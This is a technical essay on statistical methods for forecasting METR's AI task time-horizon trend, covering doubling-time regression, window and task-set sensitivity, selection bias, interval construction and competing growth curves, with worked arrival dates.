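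"Human level" is not a fixed point on the index either. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single number can't rank people and models correctly on both, so the post uses four, one for each type of skill. A forecaster would then have a separate date for reaching human level on each.

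## Estimating the doubling time from a few noisy models

An error in the starting level shifts every date by the same amount, but an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling still to go. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024 with a 39-minute horizon. At 218 days per doubling, o1 was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away from a horizon of one working month. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to the wait, while making the doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

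### Fitting the line

METR gets the doubling time from a linear regression, which finds the straight line that comes closest to a set of points. The table lists six models that set records when they came out, with their 50% horizons on both of METR's earlier task sets.

| Model | Release date | Days since March 2023 GPT-4 | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | log2 of TH1.1 horizon |
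|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4, November version | 6 November 2023 | 237 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 56 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 94 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 138 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 289 | 320 | 8.32 |

With *x* for the number of days and *y* for the logarithm of the horizon, the regression chooses the line y = a + b × x that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope is

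b = Σ (x − average x)(y − average y) ÷ Σ (x − average x)²

For the six models, the numerator is 5,528 and the denominator is about 757,000, so *b* is 0.0073 doublings a day. The doubling time is 1 ÷ *b*, or 137 days. METR's fit includes several more models from 2024 and gives 131 days.

METR gets the 95% interval for the doubling time by the same resampling it uses for single horizons, refitting the line for each of 10,000 draws. For the original 207-day estimate, the interval ran from 166 to 240 days. It is fairly narrow because all the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set mostly shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope much.

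The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for the choice of models or of the year in which the fit begins. Kwa and colleagues got similar slopes when they weighted the tasks differently or gave more weight to the more precisely measured models. The success threshold also made little difference, with horizons doubling every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%.

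### How much a single model matters

A model's influence on the slope depends on how far its release date is from the average date. A model released near the average date can move the line up or down but barely tilts it. Among the 12 models in the original fit, GPT-2 contributes about 45% of the denominator of the slope formula, because it came out years before most of the others.

GPT-2 is also one of the hardest models to measure. METR's tools did not work with it, so Kwa and colleagues assumed it would fail all but the very short tasks. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method, Kwa writes that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope is much the same. Half a second would give a doubling time of about 186 days and three seconds about 214. Both are well inside the original interval, but the difference between them moves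 the worked example's date by almost five months.

A short window has no such distant point, but it is much more sensitive to each measurement. The four 2025 models in the table give a doubling time of 120 days. That would become 203 days if Opus 4.5's true horizon were half its measured value, and 85 days if it were twice the measured value. Opus 4.5's 95% interval allows for errors of about that size in both directions. With the two GPT-4 versions included, the same errors would give 147 and 128 days.

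The uncertainty of a slope is generally inversely proportional to the square root of the sum in the formula's denominator. If new models come out at a steady rate, doubling the window doubles the number of models and spreads them over twice the time. That makes the sum eight times as large and the slope about 2.8 times as precise.

METR had this problem at the start of its project. Its first tasks took people at least a minute, which left it with only nine models to measure, all from 2023 and 2024. Those nine models gave a doubling time of about six months, while the 2024 models alone gave about three. Kwa and colleagues did not trust an extrapolation from either. They wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, so they could include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which tripled the length of the record.

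The number of models is still small. METR estimated horizons for 33 models on TH1, 17 of them frontier models, and re-estimated 14 on TH1.1, 11 of them frontier models. It left out the rest because companies had withdrawn them, they would have needed major changes to the scaffold, or they were far behind the best models of their time. Without the two GPT-4 versions from 2023, about nine frontier models remain for the trend since 2024.

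### How the choice of window changes the date

METR publishes doubling times for three windows on each task set. The table applies each one to the worked example, which starts at 320 minutes on 24 November 2025 and needs 4.97 more doublings.

| Models included | TH1 doubling time | Working month | TH1.1 doubling time | Working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | late July 2028 | 196 days | late July 2028 |
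| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | late February 2028 | 131 days (107–161) | early September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | late May 2027 | 89 days | early February 2027 |

On TH1.1, changing the first year from 2019 to 2024 moves the arrival date by 17 months. The interval for the middle window, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to arrival dates from mid-May 2027 to early February 2028, a range of only nine months. The interval therefore leaves out the larger part of the uncertainty in the pace, which comes from the choice of first year.

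Even estimates for a single year differ. For 2024, the early METR data gave a doubling time of about 90 days, while the complete TH1 task set gave 143 days in Kwa and colleagues' comparison with another benchmark. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated around 185 days for 2024, about 135 days for 2025 up to that point, and 210 days for the historical trend. In the worked example, the three estimates for 2024 give arrival dates of February 2027, November 2027 and late May 2028.

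Long windows have the opposite weakness. If the pace really has changed, they average the old pace with the new one. Suppose a horizon doubles every 200 days for two years and then every 100 days for one year. A line through evenly spaced readings from all three years gives a doubling time of about 159 days. The last year supplies a third of the data, but its growth gets only about a quarter of the weight in the slope, because a regression gives the most weight to growth in the middle of the window.

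The same trade-off applies to any claim about a recent speedup. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved at 1.9 times their historical rate, but that ratio depends on the baseline period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the period as March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development.) That period falls after the apparent speedup of 2024, so the baseline pace was already fast. A line fitted to all models since 2023 would show only part of a recent speedup.

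### Whether the pace changed in 2024

People noticed the speedup in the data before anyone tested for it. A line fitted to a noisy series from the year where the trend seems to bend will usually be steeper than the true trend. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it treats the first year as fixed in advance. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), but they left a formal test for a change of slope in 2024 to future work because they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025.

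Measurement error alone is too small to explain the difference between 196 and 89 days. On TH1.1, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes, with an interval of 3 to 10. Opus 4.5, released 560 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which is six doublings at 93 days each. Even if GPT-4o's true horizon were at the top of its interval and Opus 4.5's at the bottom of its own, the doubling time would be 137 days, still well below 196.

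But starting from GPT-4o makes growth look faster, because the window then leaves out a slow stretch and includes the recovery that followed. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and over the 14 months between it and GPT-4o the horizon grew by only half a doubling. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the average doubling time is 151 days.

Some of the 2024 growth in horizons may also have taken less improvement in ability than it seems. The best horizon on TH1 rose that year from about 9 minutes to 39, mostly in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. This probably accounts for only a small part of the speedup, because METR's horizons follow Fithian's measure of ability closely.

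A fairer test is to check which account best predicts models that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI did this in April 2026. For METR's horizons, it fitted each of eight candidate trends to the models released up to January 2024, predicted the later ones, added one more model to the fit, and repeated this until the data ran out. It scored the trends mainly on their errors over the following six months, a period it had chosen beforehand. A bend that only fits noise does badly on this test because later models don't follow it.

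The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A model's type is known without looking at its score, so this split doesn't depend on picking a year from the graph. But Epoch AI points out that other things changed in the same few months, including how much computing power models used to answer a question and how much reinforcement learning companies applied. Several curves that bend upwards gradually did about as well, so the test supports a speedup but doesn't establish its size. The three measures that sped up also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

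Models released after Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility are another test, because nobody could have chosen the window to fit them. The last model in their paper was o3, at 121 minutes on TH1.1. If the best models reached about 40 hours in mid-November 2026, that is 4.3 doublings in 578 days, or one every 134 days. Starting from o3 probably makes the pace look too slow, because o3 was unusually good for its date. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months earlier, gives 118 days. Both figures are rough, because METR changed its tasks in between and the 40-hour figure is approximate. They suggest that the pace increased after 2023, but to less than one doubling every 89 days.

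### What changing the tasks did to the slope

The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 enough to make the worked example's date almost six months earlier. Part of the change could come from the smaller set of models, but the effect is much the same for the six models in the first table alone. Their doubling time is 172 days with the TH1 horizons and 137 days with the TH1.1 horizons.

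About three quarters of this apparent speedup comes from the two GPT-4 versions from 2023, whose new horizon estimates are much lower. They are at the early end of the window, where a change in horizon affects the slope of the line most. If only their estimates had changed, the six-model doubling time would have fallen from 172 to 145 days. Longer estimated horizons for the four newer models account for the other eight days.

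The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days because the GPT-4 versions are close to the middle of that longer window. Lowering a point in the middle makes the line fit worse but hardly changes its slope. METR did find a slightly worse fit.

The new figure of 131 days lies just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211, but the shift is still larger than one would expect by chance. METR notes that the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 kept 155 of TH1's 170 tasks, although METR revised 53 of them. METR chose the 73 added tasks without a strict rule for what counts as suitable, so a third task set could shift the trend again.

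The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used TH1.1 and TH2 tasks together, reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between TH1.1's estimates for the windows since 2023 and since 2024, and inside the interval of the since-2023 estimate. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, growth at that rate reaches the working month in late May 2027, about six weeks before the date calculated earlier from the update's level of about 40 hours. That difference is small considering how much the task set changed.

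The TH2 tasks affect the newest models' horizons most, so a mistake in the lengths of those tasks would change the slope of the line by moving its right end, as the lowered GPT-4 horizons did by moving its left end.

### Fitting only the record-setters

Fitting the trend only to frontier models favors models whose horizons were overestimated by chance. When several models are about equally good, the one with the largest positive random error is most likely to set the record, so a record-setter's measured horizon is on average a little too long. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

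If the excess is the same in every year, it raises the whole line and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The estimated doubling time is too short if the excess grows, which can happen because the measurements become noisier or because more models compete for each record.

The size of this effect can be estimated from METR's error bars, which have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. That corresponds to a typical random error of half a doubling. With one candidate for the record, the average excess is zero, but the highest of three equally good candidates reads 0.42 doublings too high on average. If the number of candidates had risen from one in 2023 to three in late 2025, the true growth would have been 6.1 doublings rather than the measured 6.5, and the true doubling time 140 days rather than 131. The actual bias is probably smaller, because much of the error comes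 from the choice of tasks and affects all models alike.

METR's move to the Inspect platform gives a small check for the winner's curse, because METR reran five models on the unchanged TH1 tasks. Four of them had set records when they came out, and the horizons of three of those four fell. Opus 4.5's fell slightly, GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly, from 56 to 59. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only one that had not set a record, rose the most. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, but METR has another explanation for GPT-4o and o3: both did significantly better with the old software's scaffold. There is no sign that the overestimate grows over time, since the oldest of the three models had the largest percentage fall.

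*how to game the metr plot* argues more broadly that the steady trend is almost a tautology, because METR mainly tests models it expects to push the frontier, on the kinds of tasks developers are trying to improve on. This selection explains why the plotted horizons keep rising, since a model enters the fit only if it beats the previous best, but not why they rise at a steady pace. The method doesn't determine how many months pass before a better model appears, which is what the doubling time measures.

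The choice of models could still distort the estimated pace. METR warns that its results aren't a complete record of the most capable models, since it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting on its own. If METR skips a model that would have set a record, the series doesn't reach that model's level until a later release, so the trend looks slower than it was.

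Epoch AI tested whether the choice of models drives the apparent speedup by preparing the data in four ways:

- It used only record-setting models, as METR does.
- It used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records.
- It recorded the best available score for every day, so that a long wait between records counts as a period without progress.
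- It drew a straight line between successive records and read off a value for every day, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress.

Its main conclusions were the same for all four. Selecting only record-setting models can therefore explain a slightly inflated level and perhaps a few percent of the slope, but not the speedup.

### Errors in release dates and human times

The regression treats release dates as exact, but a model's release date only roughly indicates when its developer was able to build it. Random errors in the dates spread the points out sideways, which flattens the fitted line and makes the doubling time look longer. The measured slope equals the true slope multiplied by V ÷ (V + v), where V is the variance of the true dates and v is the variance of the errors.

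Errors in dates are another reason to distrust estimates from short windows. An error of about a month in each date lengthens the estimated doubling time by about 8% for models spread evenly over a single year, but by less than 1% for the six models since 2023.

A change in the average delay between training and release distorts the slope even in long windows. Suppose companies waited six months to release a model in early 2023 and two months in late 2025. The models in the table would then span 1,106 days by the dates when training ended, instead of 986, and the doubling time would be 12% longer, at 147 days instead of 131. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimated training dates as one of a series of checks, and found that these checks left the results largely unchanged.

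OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested replacements that OpenAI describes as equivalent and plotted them at the original release dates. If the replacements are better than the originals, their measured horizons are too long for those dates and the true doubling time is slightly shorter than 207 days.

Random errors in the human times have little effect on the slope, again because all the models attempt the same tasks. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task length by a random factor as large as the typical difference between people's times, the projected date of a one-month horizon changed very little.

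The noise correction in METR's March 2026 note cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third but hardly changes the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. A fit to the uncorrected horizons that ends with Opus 4.6 therefore probably gives a doubling time that is a little too short.

Errors that depend on a task's length can do much more damage, as Kwa and colleagues found when they repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's creators had sorted its tasks by how long they thought an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need. Tasks labeled as under 15 minutes were assigned an average length of 3.9 minutes. When METR gave four of these tasks to its own contractors, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. For two tasks labeled as one to four hours, the contractors' times matched the estimates well.

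The time estimates were thus about eight times too low for short tasks and about right for long ones. This lowered the measured horizons of weak models, which depend on short tasks, and left those of strong models roughly correct. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. o1, from December 2024, had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled six times between the two models on SWE-bench Verified, but only 2.6 times on METR's tasks.

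The trend on SWE-bench Verified gave a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. In the worked example, using the shorter doubling time moves the projected arrival of the working-month horizon from early November 2027 to early November 2026.

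## From uncertain inputs to a range of dates

The worked example gives a single date, early September 2027, but its two main inputs, the starting level and the doubling time, are both uncertain. There are too few long tasks to measure the starting level precisely, and the doubling time is estimated from a short, noisy series of models. Combining the two errors gives a range of dates.

### Combining the two errors

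With *n* doublings still to go, an error of one day in the doubling time D moves the date by *n* days, and an error of one doubling in the starting level S moves it by D days. Independent errors sometimes cancel, so adding their sizes would overstate the total. Their variances do add. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of an error.)

variance of the date ≈ n² × variance of D + D² × variance of log2(S)

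METR publishes 95% intervals, which are 3.92 standard deviations wide if the errors follow a bell curve. METR's 131-day doubling time has an interval of 107 to 161 days, so its standard deviation is about 14 days. Claude Opus 4.5's interval of 170 to 729 minutes is 2.1 doublings wide, so its standard deviation is 0.54 doublings.

A working month is 4.97 doublings away, so uncertainty in the doubling time contributes an error of about 68 days. Uncertainty in the starting level contributes about 70 days. The combined error is √(68² + 70²), or 98 days, which gives a 95% range of 192 days either side of early September 2027.

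| Threshold | Error from doubling time | Error from starting level | Combined error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 40 days | 70 days | 81 days | early July 2026 to mid-May 2027 |
| Working month | 68 days | 70 days | 98 days | late February 2027 to mid-March 2028 |
| Working year | 118 days | 70 days | 137 days | late March 2028 to mid-September 2029 |
| 125 working years | 214 days | 70 days | 225 days | early April 2030 to early September 2032 |

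The errors from the starting level and the doubling time are equal at 5.1 doublings, or a threshold of about 180 hours. Measuring the current model better would narrow the range most for nearer thresholds and help little for distant ones. For a threshold of one working year, knowing the starting level perfectly would only reduce the combined error from 137 to 118 days.

The formula treats the two errors as independent, which they probably aren't. If the lengths of the long tasks are overestimated, the starting level will be too high and the slope too steep, and both make the date too early. The combined error for the working month would be 120 days if the two effects had a correlation of 0.5, and 139 days if they had a correlation of 1. The actual correlation can't be worked out from the two published intervals. METR could estimate it by drawing a random set of tasks, refitting every model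 and the trend line to that set, calculating the date, and repeating this thousands of times.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster has fitted the right curve. On TH1.1, changing the first year of the fit from 2019 to 2024 moves the arrival date of the working month by 17 months, more than the 13-month range in the table. Resampling tasks doesn't reveal this kind of error, because the forecaster fits the same type of curve to every sample.

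### Why dates are skewed

The ranges in the table are symmetric because the formula is an approximation for small errors. The arrival date depends on the number of doublings divided by the growth rate, and dividing by an uncertain number makes the late side of the range longer.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that doubling times of four months and eight months are equally likely, and the threshold is five doublings away. The wait is either 20 or 40 months, which averages 30 months. The growth rates are a quarter and an eighth of a doubling per month, which average three sixteenths, and at that rate five doublings take about 27 months. The average of the two horizons reaches the threshold, 32 times the starting value, even earlier, after about 23 months, because the horizon in the fast case grows so much larger than in the slow one.

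The same beliefs give 30, 27 or 23 months, depending on what the forecaster averages. The median avoids this problem because if the median doubling time is six months, the median wait for five doublings is 30 months, whether the forecaster works with doubling times or growth rates. A 5% chance that growth stops and the threshold is never reached makes the average date infinite but moves the median only slightly.

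METR's interval for the doubling time already has some of this skew, running from 24 days below the estimate of 131 days to 30 days above it. Those differences move the projected date for the working month 119 days earlier or 149 days later.

### Solving a fitted line for the date

Forecasters normally use a trend line to predict a horizon from a date. Inverse prediction uses the line the other way round, to find the date at which it reaches a given horizon. The line through the six frontier models from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 is

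y = 1.07 + 0.0073 × x

where *x* is the number of days since 14 March 2023 and *y* is log2 of the horizon in minutes. A working month is 10,020 minutes, and log2(10,020) = 13.29. Solving for *x* gives (13.29 − 1.07) ÷ 0.0073, or about 1,674 days, which is mid-October 2027. This is later than in the worked example mainly because the six-model line has a doubling time of 137 days.

One way to get a range is to divide the uncertainty in the line's height at that date by the line's slope. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (2017), a statistics paper on dose-response studies, uses this approach to estimate the dose that produces a given effect. The six models scatter around their line with a standard deviation of about 0.66 doublings. With so few points, the 95% interval for the line's height in October 2027 extends about 2.4 doublings in each direction. Dividing by 0.0073 doublings a day gives 326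 days, so the range runs from late November 2026 to early September 2028.

That range is symmetric, so it misses the skew. Fieller's interval, a standard method for ratios, includes it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, constructs the interval by testing every possible value of the ratio and keeping those that the data do not reject. An arrival date is also a ratio, the distance to the threshold divided by the slope. For a line *a* + *b* × *x*, the method keeps every date *x* for which

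|a + b × x − log2(T)| ≤ k × standard error of the line at x

The standard error grows with the distance from the average release date. For a 95% interval from six points, *k* is 2.78. For the six models, Fieller's interval runs from late January 2027 to early January 2029, or from about eight months before the central date to 15 months after it.

Fieller's interval can also be unbounded. *Ratios* (2007), a short guide to the method, explains that the interval is finite only if the denominator is significantly different from zero. For an arrival date, the denominator is the slope. If the data are compatible with a slope of zero, the trend may never reach the threshold, so the interval has no latest date.

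*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) distinguishes three kinds of interval, one that is bounded, one that includes everything outside a gap, and one that includes every value. If the standard error of the worked example's growth rate were 60% of the rate instead of about 10%, the interval would contain every date before about October 2015 and every date after early September 2026. The past dates come from falling trend lines, which would have been at the threshold years ago. If the data also could not show that the current model was below the threshold, the interval would include every date.

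A method that always gives finite limits can be worse than one that sometimes gives an unbounded interval. *Ratios* cites proofs that such a method's true confidence level can be arbitrarily far from the stated one. If a forecaster divides by a poorly known slope and reports a finite "95% range", that range may have much less than a 95% chance of containing the true date.

METR's trend since 2023 does not have this problem, because its growth rate is more than nine times its standard error, but shorter series do. Because of rounding, OpenAI's published figures for the 80% horizon on its internal tasks are consistent with no growth, so a forecast of when that horizon reaches a working month has an earliest date but no latest one.

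### When the first model crosses

All these calculations estimate when the trend line crosses the threshold. Someone preparing safeguards needs to know when a model first crosses it, which can be earlier or later.

Scatter around the trend line makes the first crossing of a threshold earlier. At 131 days per doubling, a model half a doubling above the line reaches any threshold about 65 days before the line does. Gaps between releases delay the first crossing, because the line rises every day but the best available model improves only when a company releases a new one.

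The table below shows how the two effects combine if releases are evenly spaced and models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

| Time between releases | Average first crossing without scatter | Average first crossing with scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days after the line | 20 days before the line |
| 60 days | 30 days after | 13 days after |
| 120 days | 60 days after | 56 days after |

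When more companies compete at the frontier, the first crossing comes earlier even if the trend is no steeper. The table probably overstates the effect of scatter for METR's data, because a line through record-setting models already lies above the average model.

Measurement errors can also produce an early crossing. The trend starting from Opus 4.5 reaches Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in late April 2026, more than two months after that model's release. But after the noise correction in METR's March 2026 note, the model's horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, which the trend reaches at the end of January, so Opus 4.6 may have been almost exactly on the trend. A forecaster who counts a threshold as crossed after one measurement above it will therefore tend to record the crossing too early. METR's late and skipped measurements make the first recorded crossing later.

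### METR's range for a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their own forecast by simulation. They changed one source of error at a time, made 10,000 random changes to the data for each, and recorded the date on which the refitted trend reached 167 hours. They varied the following:

- the tasks, the attempts at each task and the models included in the fit, by random resampling
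- the statistical method, using ten combinations of task weights and regularization strengths
- the human times, by multiplying each by a random factor typical of the differences between people

The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's discussion gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, which fits that width, but its introduction gives the end as mid-2031.

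The variance formula gives a narrower 80% range for this forecast, about 13 months wide. This calculation starts from o3, using METR's interval of 48 to 165 minutes for its horizon, and uses the 207-day doubling time with its interval of 166 to 240 days. The range is probably narrower largely because the formula leaves out the choice of models and statistical method.

A separate fit to only the 2024 and 2025 models put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, though Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in such a short window. Yet METR's January 2026 inputs gave a date of early September 2027, about nine months before the main interval began. The simulation had covered random errors within the long-run trend, but the later forecast differed mainly because it used a shorter window and a new task set.

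Kwa and colleagues had warned about this kind of error. They wrote that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and from whether benchmark results carry over to real work, and the simulation includes neither.

### Resampling the models

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) repeated the exercise with newer data in *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October paper on whether companies will use AI to build software instead of buying it. They fitted a line to METR's frontier models since 2023, leaving out any with a horizon above 16 hours, and got a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154). They then resampled the models 10,000 times and recorded when each refitted line reached 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours.

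The line reaches a working week around December 2026 and a working month around September 2027. For the month, the middle 90% of the resampled dates runs from April 2027 to February 2028. The equivalent fit to models since 2019 reaches the two thresholds in November 2027 and November 2028. This slower trend's date for the working month is about nine months after the end of the faster trend's range. Someone choosing between the two trends faces more uncertainty than either range shows.

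Requiring 80% success moves the arrival date for the working month to between September 2028 and August 2030, depending on which trend the forecaster uses. The date for the working year moves to between January 2030 and August 2032.

The 90% range for the working month is almost the same as the one from the variance formula, which runs from late March 2027 to mid-February 2028, but the two ranges mostly describe different errors. Malo and colleagues resampled models and left out the uncertainty in METR's tasks, while METR's intervals come from resampling tasks and attempts. If the errors were fully independent, combining them would give a standard deviation of about 135 days and a 95% range from mid-December 2026 to late May 2028. The true standard deviation is probably somewhat smaller, since errors from the choice of tasks also contribute to the scatter between models.

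Malo and colleagues also tested the method on past data. They fitted the trend only to frontier models from 2023 and 2024, then used it to predict the horizons of the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is 1.85 doublings, or about eight months of progress at 129 days per doubling.

All eight models were above the earlier trend, which suggests that its slope was wrong or that the pace had changed. If the trend had been right, scatter would have put some of them below it. Resampling the models from 2023 and 2024 could not have shown a later change in pace. Malo and colleagues caution that model selection and changes in the task mix could also have contributed, and that the result is not evidence of further acceleration.

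### How forecast errors grow with distance

AI time horizons have too short a history to show how wrong trend forecasts usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied forecast errors using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock.

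This differs from METR's regression in how long a shock lasts. In a regression, if one model lands above the line, the next is still expected to land near it. In a random walk, the shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value. The worked example does this too, starting from Opus 4.5's measured horizon instead of the fitted line.

Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from only the first and last points of the record. For METR's horizons, this gives an average doubling time of 151 days from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. At that rate, the horizon would reach one working month in mid-December 2027.

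Their formula gives the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* yearly changes and measured in units of the technology's yearly noise:

expected squared error = (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The *τ*² ÷ *m* term comes from error in the estimated drift, and plays the same role as the doubling-time term in the variance formula for arrival dates. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record, and at longer horizons the drift term is larger. The arrival-date formula has no counterpart to the *τ* term because it assumes that the trend continues without new shocks.

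Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making more than 6,000 forecasts, starting from each possible past date and looking up to 20 years ahead. They estimated the drift for each forecast from the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with distance roughly as predicted, but the mean squared error was about twice what the formula implied. They explained this by shocks that tend to persist, so that an unusually good year is often followed by another. Adding this persistence to the model made it match the errors well.

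The test favors the forecasts in one respect. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to leave out.

For solar panels, which had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year, they estimated a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. With the same model and parameters, the chance that the price has halved reaches 10% after about three years, 50% after about seven and 90% after about 24. This range of dates is far more skewed than any of METR's intervals, because the yearly noise in solar prices is larger than the yearly improvement.

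Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost rather than the average because uncertainty in the drift makes the average grow without limit as the forecast extends further into the future, even for a technology that is getting cheaper.

They also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable, with yearly noise typically about three quarters of the yearly improvement. METR's horizons double about 2.8 times a year, more than twice the rate at which the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, halved. If the relationship held at that speed, the noise would be about two doublings a year. By the time the trend reached a working month, the accumulated shocks alone would give the arrival date a standard deviation of about a year, compared with 98 days from the variance formula.

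That extends the relationship far beyond its data, and a year is probably too much. But METR's series has been this uneven before, with very slow growth up to GPT-4o and very fast growth after it.

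## When the doubling time itself changes

The arrival formula multiplies the number of remaining doublings by a single doubling time. If the doubling time changes before the threshold is reached, the predicted date will be wrong even if every input is correct today. Forecasters disagree about whether the doubling time will shorten or lengthen, and curves that nearly match up to the present can reach the same threshold years apart.

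### Exponential, superexponential and sigmoid growth

Exponential growth keeps the same doubling time D throughout, while in superexponential growth the doubling time gets shorter. The AI Futures Project used a simple version for *AI 2027*, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. If the next doubling takes D days, the following ones take r × D, r² × D and so on, and *n* of them take

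wait = D × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)

If *r* is 0.9, ten doublings take about 6.5 × D days, compared with 10 × D at a constant doubling time. The total time for any number of doublings never exceeds D ÷ (1 − r), which here is 10 × D, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is above 1.

A sigmoid starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling L:

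level = L ÷ (1 + 2^((m − d) ÷ D))

Here *d* is the number of days since the start date, and *m* is the day of the inflection point, when the level is half the ceiling and the daily gain in minutes is largest. Long before that day, the level doubles every D days. At the inflection point the doubling time is twice as long, and it keeps lengthening afterward.

All three kinds of curve can fit the same past data. Each curve in the table passes through the same two TH1.1 horizons, 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

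| Curve | Next doubling takes | Working month | Working year | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 151 days | mid-December 2027 | early June 2029 | late April 2032 |
| Superexponential, r = 0.9 | 100 days | early January 2027 | early July 2027 | early February 2028 |
| Sigmoid, ceiling of 334 hours | 154 days | early May 2028 | never | never |
| Sigmoid, ceiling of 10 hours 40 minutes | never happens | never | never | never |

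By mid-November 2026, the exponential curve reaches 27 hours and the superexponential one reaches 98. The reported level was about 40 hours, which rules out the sigmoid with the lower ceiling. But the sigmoid with the higher ceiling reaches 26 hours by then, almost the same as the exponential.

### Moss's four curves

Moss tested whether METR's data could tell such curves apart. The statistical model in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and makes ability follow a curve over time. Moss tried four curves:

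- a straight line, which means exponential growth in time horizons
- a quadratic, which adds a term in time squared, so that growth speeds up
- a power law, which can bend upwards or downwards
- a saturating curve, which is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability

They fit the TH1.1 results almost equally well. Moss scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points, too little to choose a winner. The projected dates at 50% success differ much more:

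| Curve | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

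The quadratic reaches the one-month threshold ten months before the straight line, and their intervals overlap. At 125 years, the threshold that stands for an Automated Coder, the gap is 31 months. The quadratic's interval also widens from 19 months to 44, because a small error in the squared term matters more the further the curve extends. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, since the analysis treats the human times as exact. The 80% dates spread in a similar way.

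Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The data barely changed the range of dates Moss had assumed at the outset, so they contain almost no information about when, or whether, that happens.

Later measurements do not show which curve is right. If Moss's month is 720 hours, reaching it from the 40 hours reported in November 2026 takes 4.2 doublings. At 110 to 131 days per doubling, the trend reaches 720 hours between mid-February and mid-May 2028, later than the quadratic's date and earlier than the straight line's.

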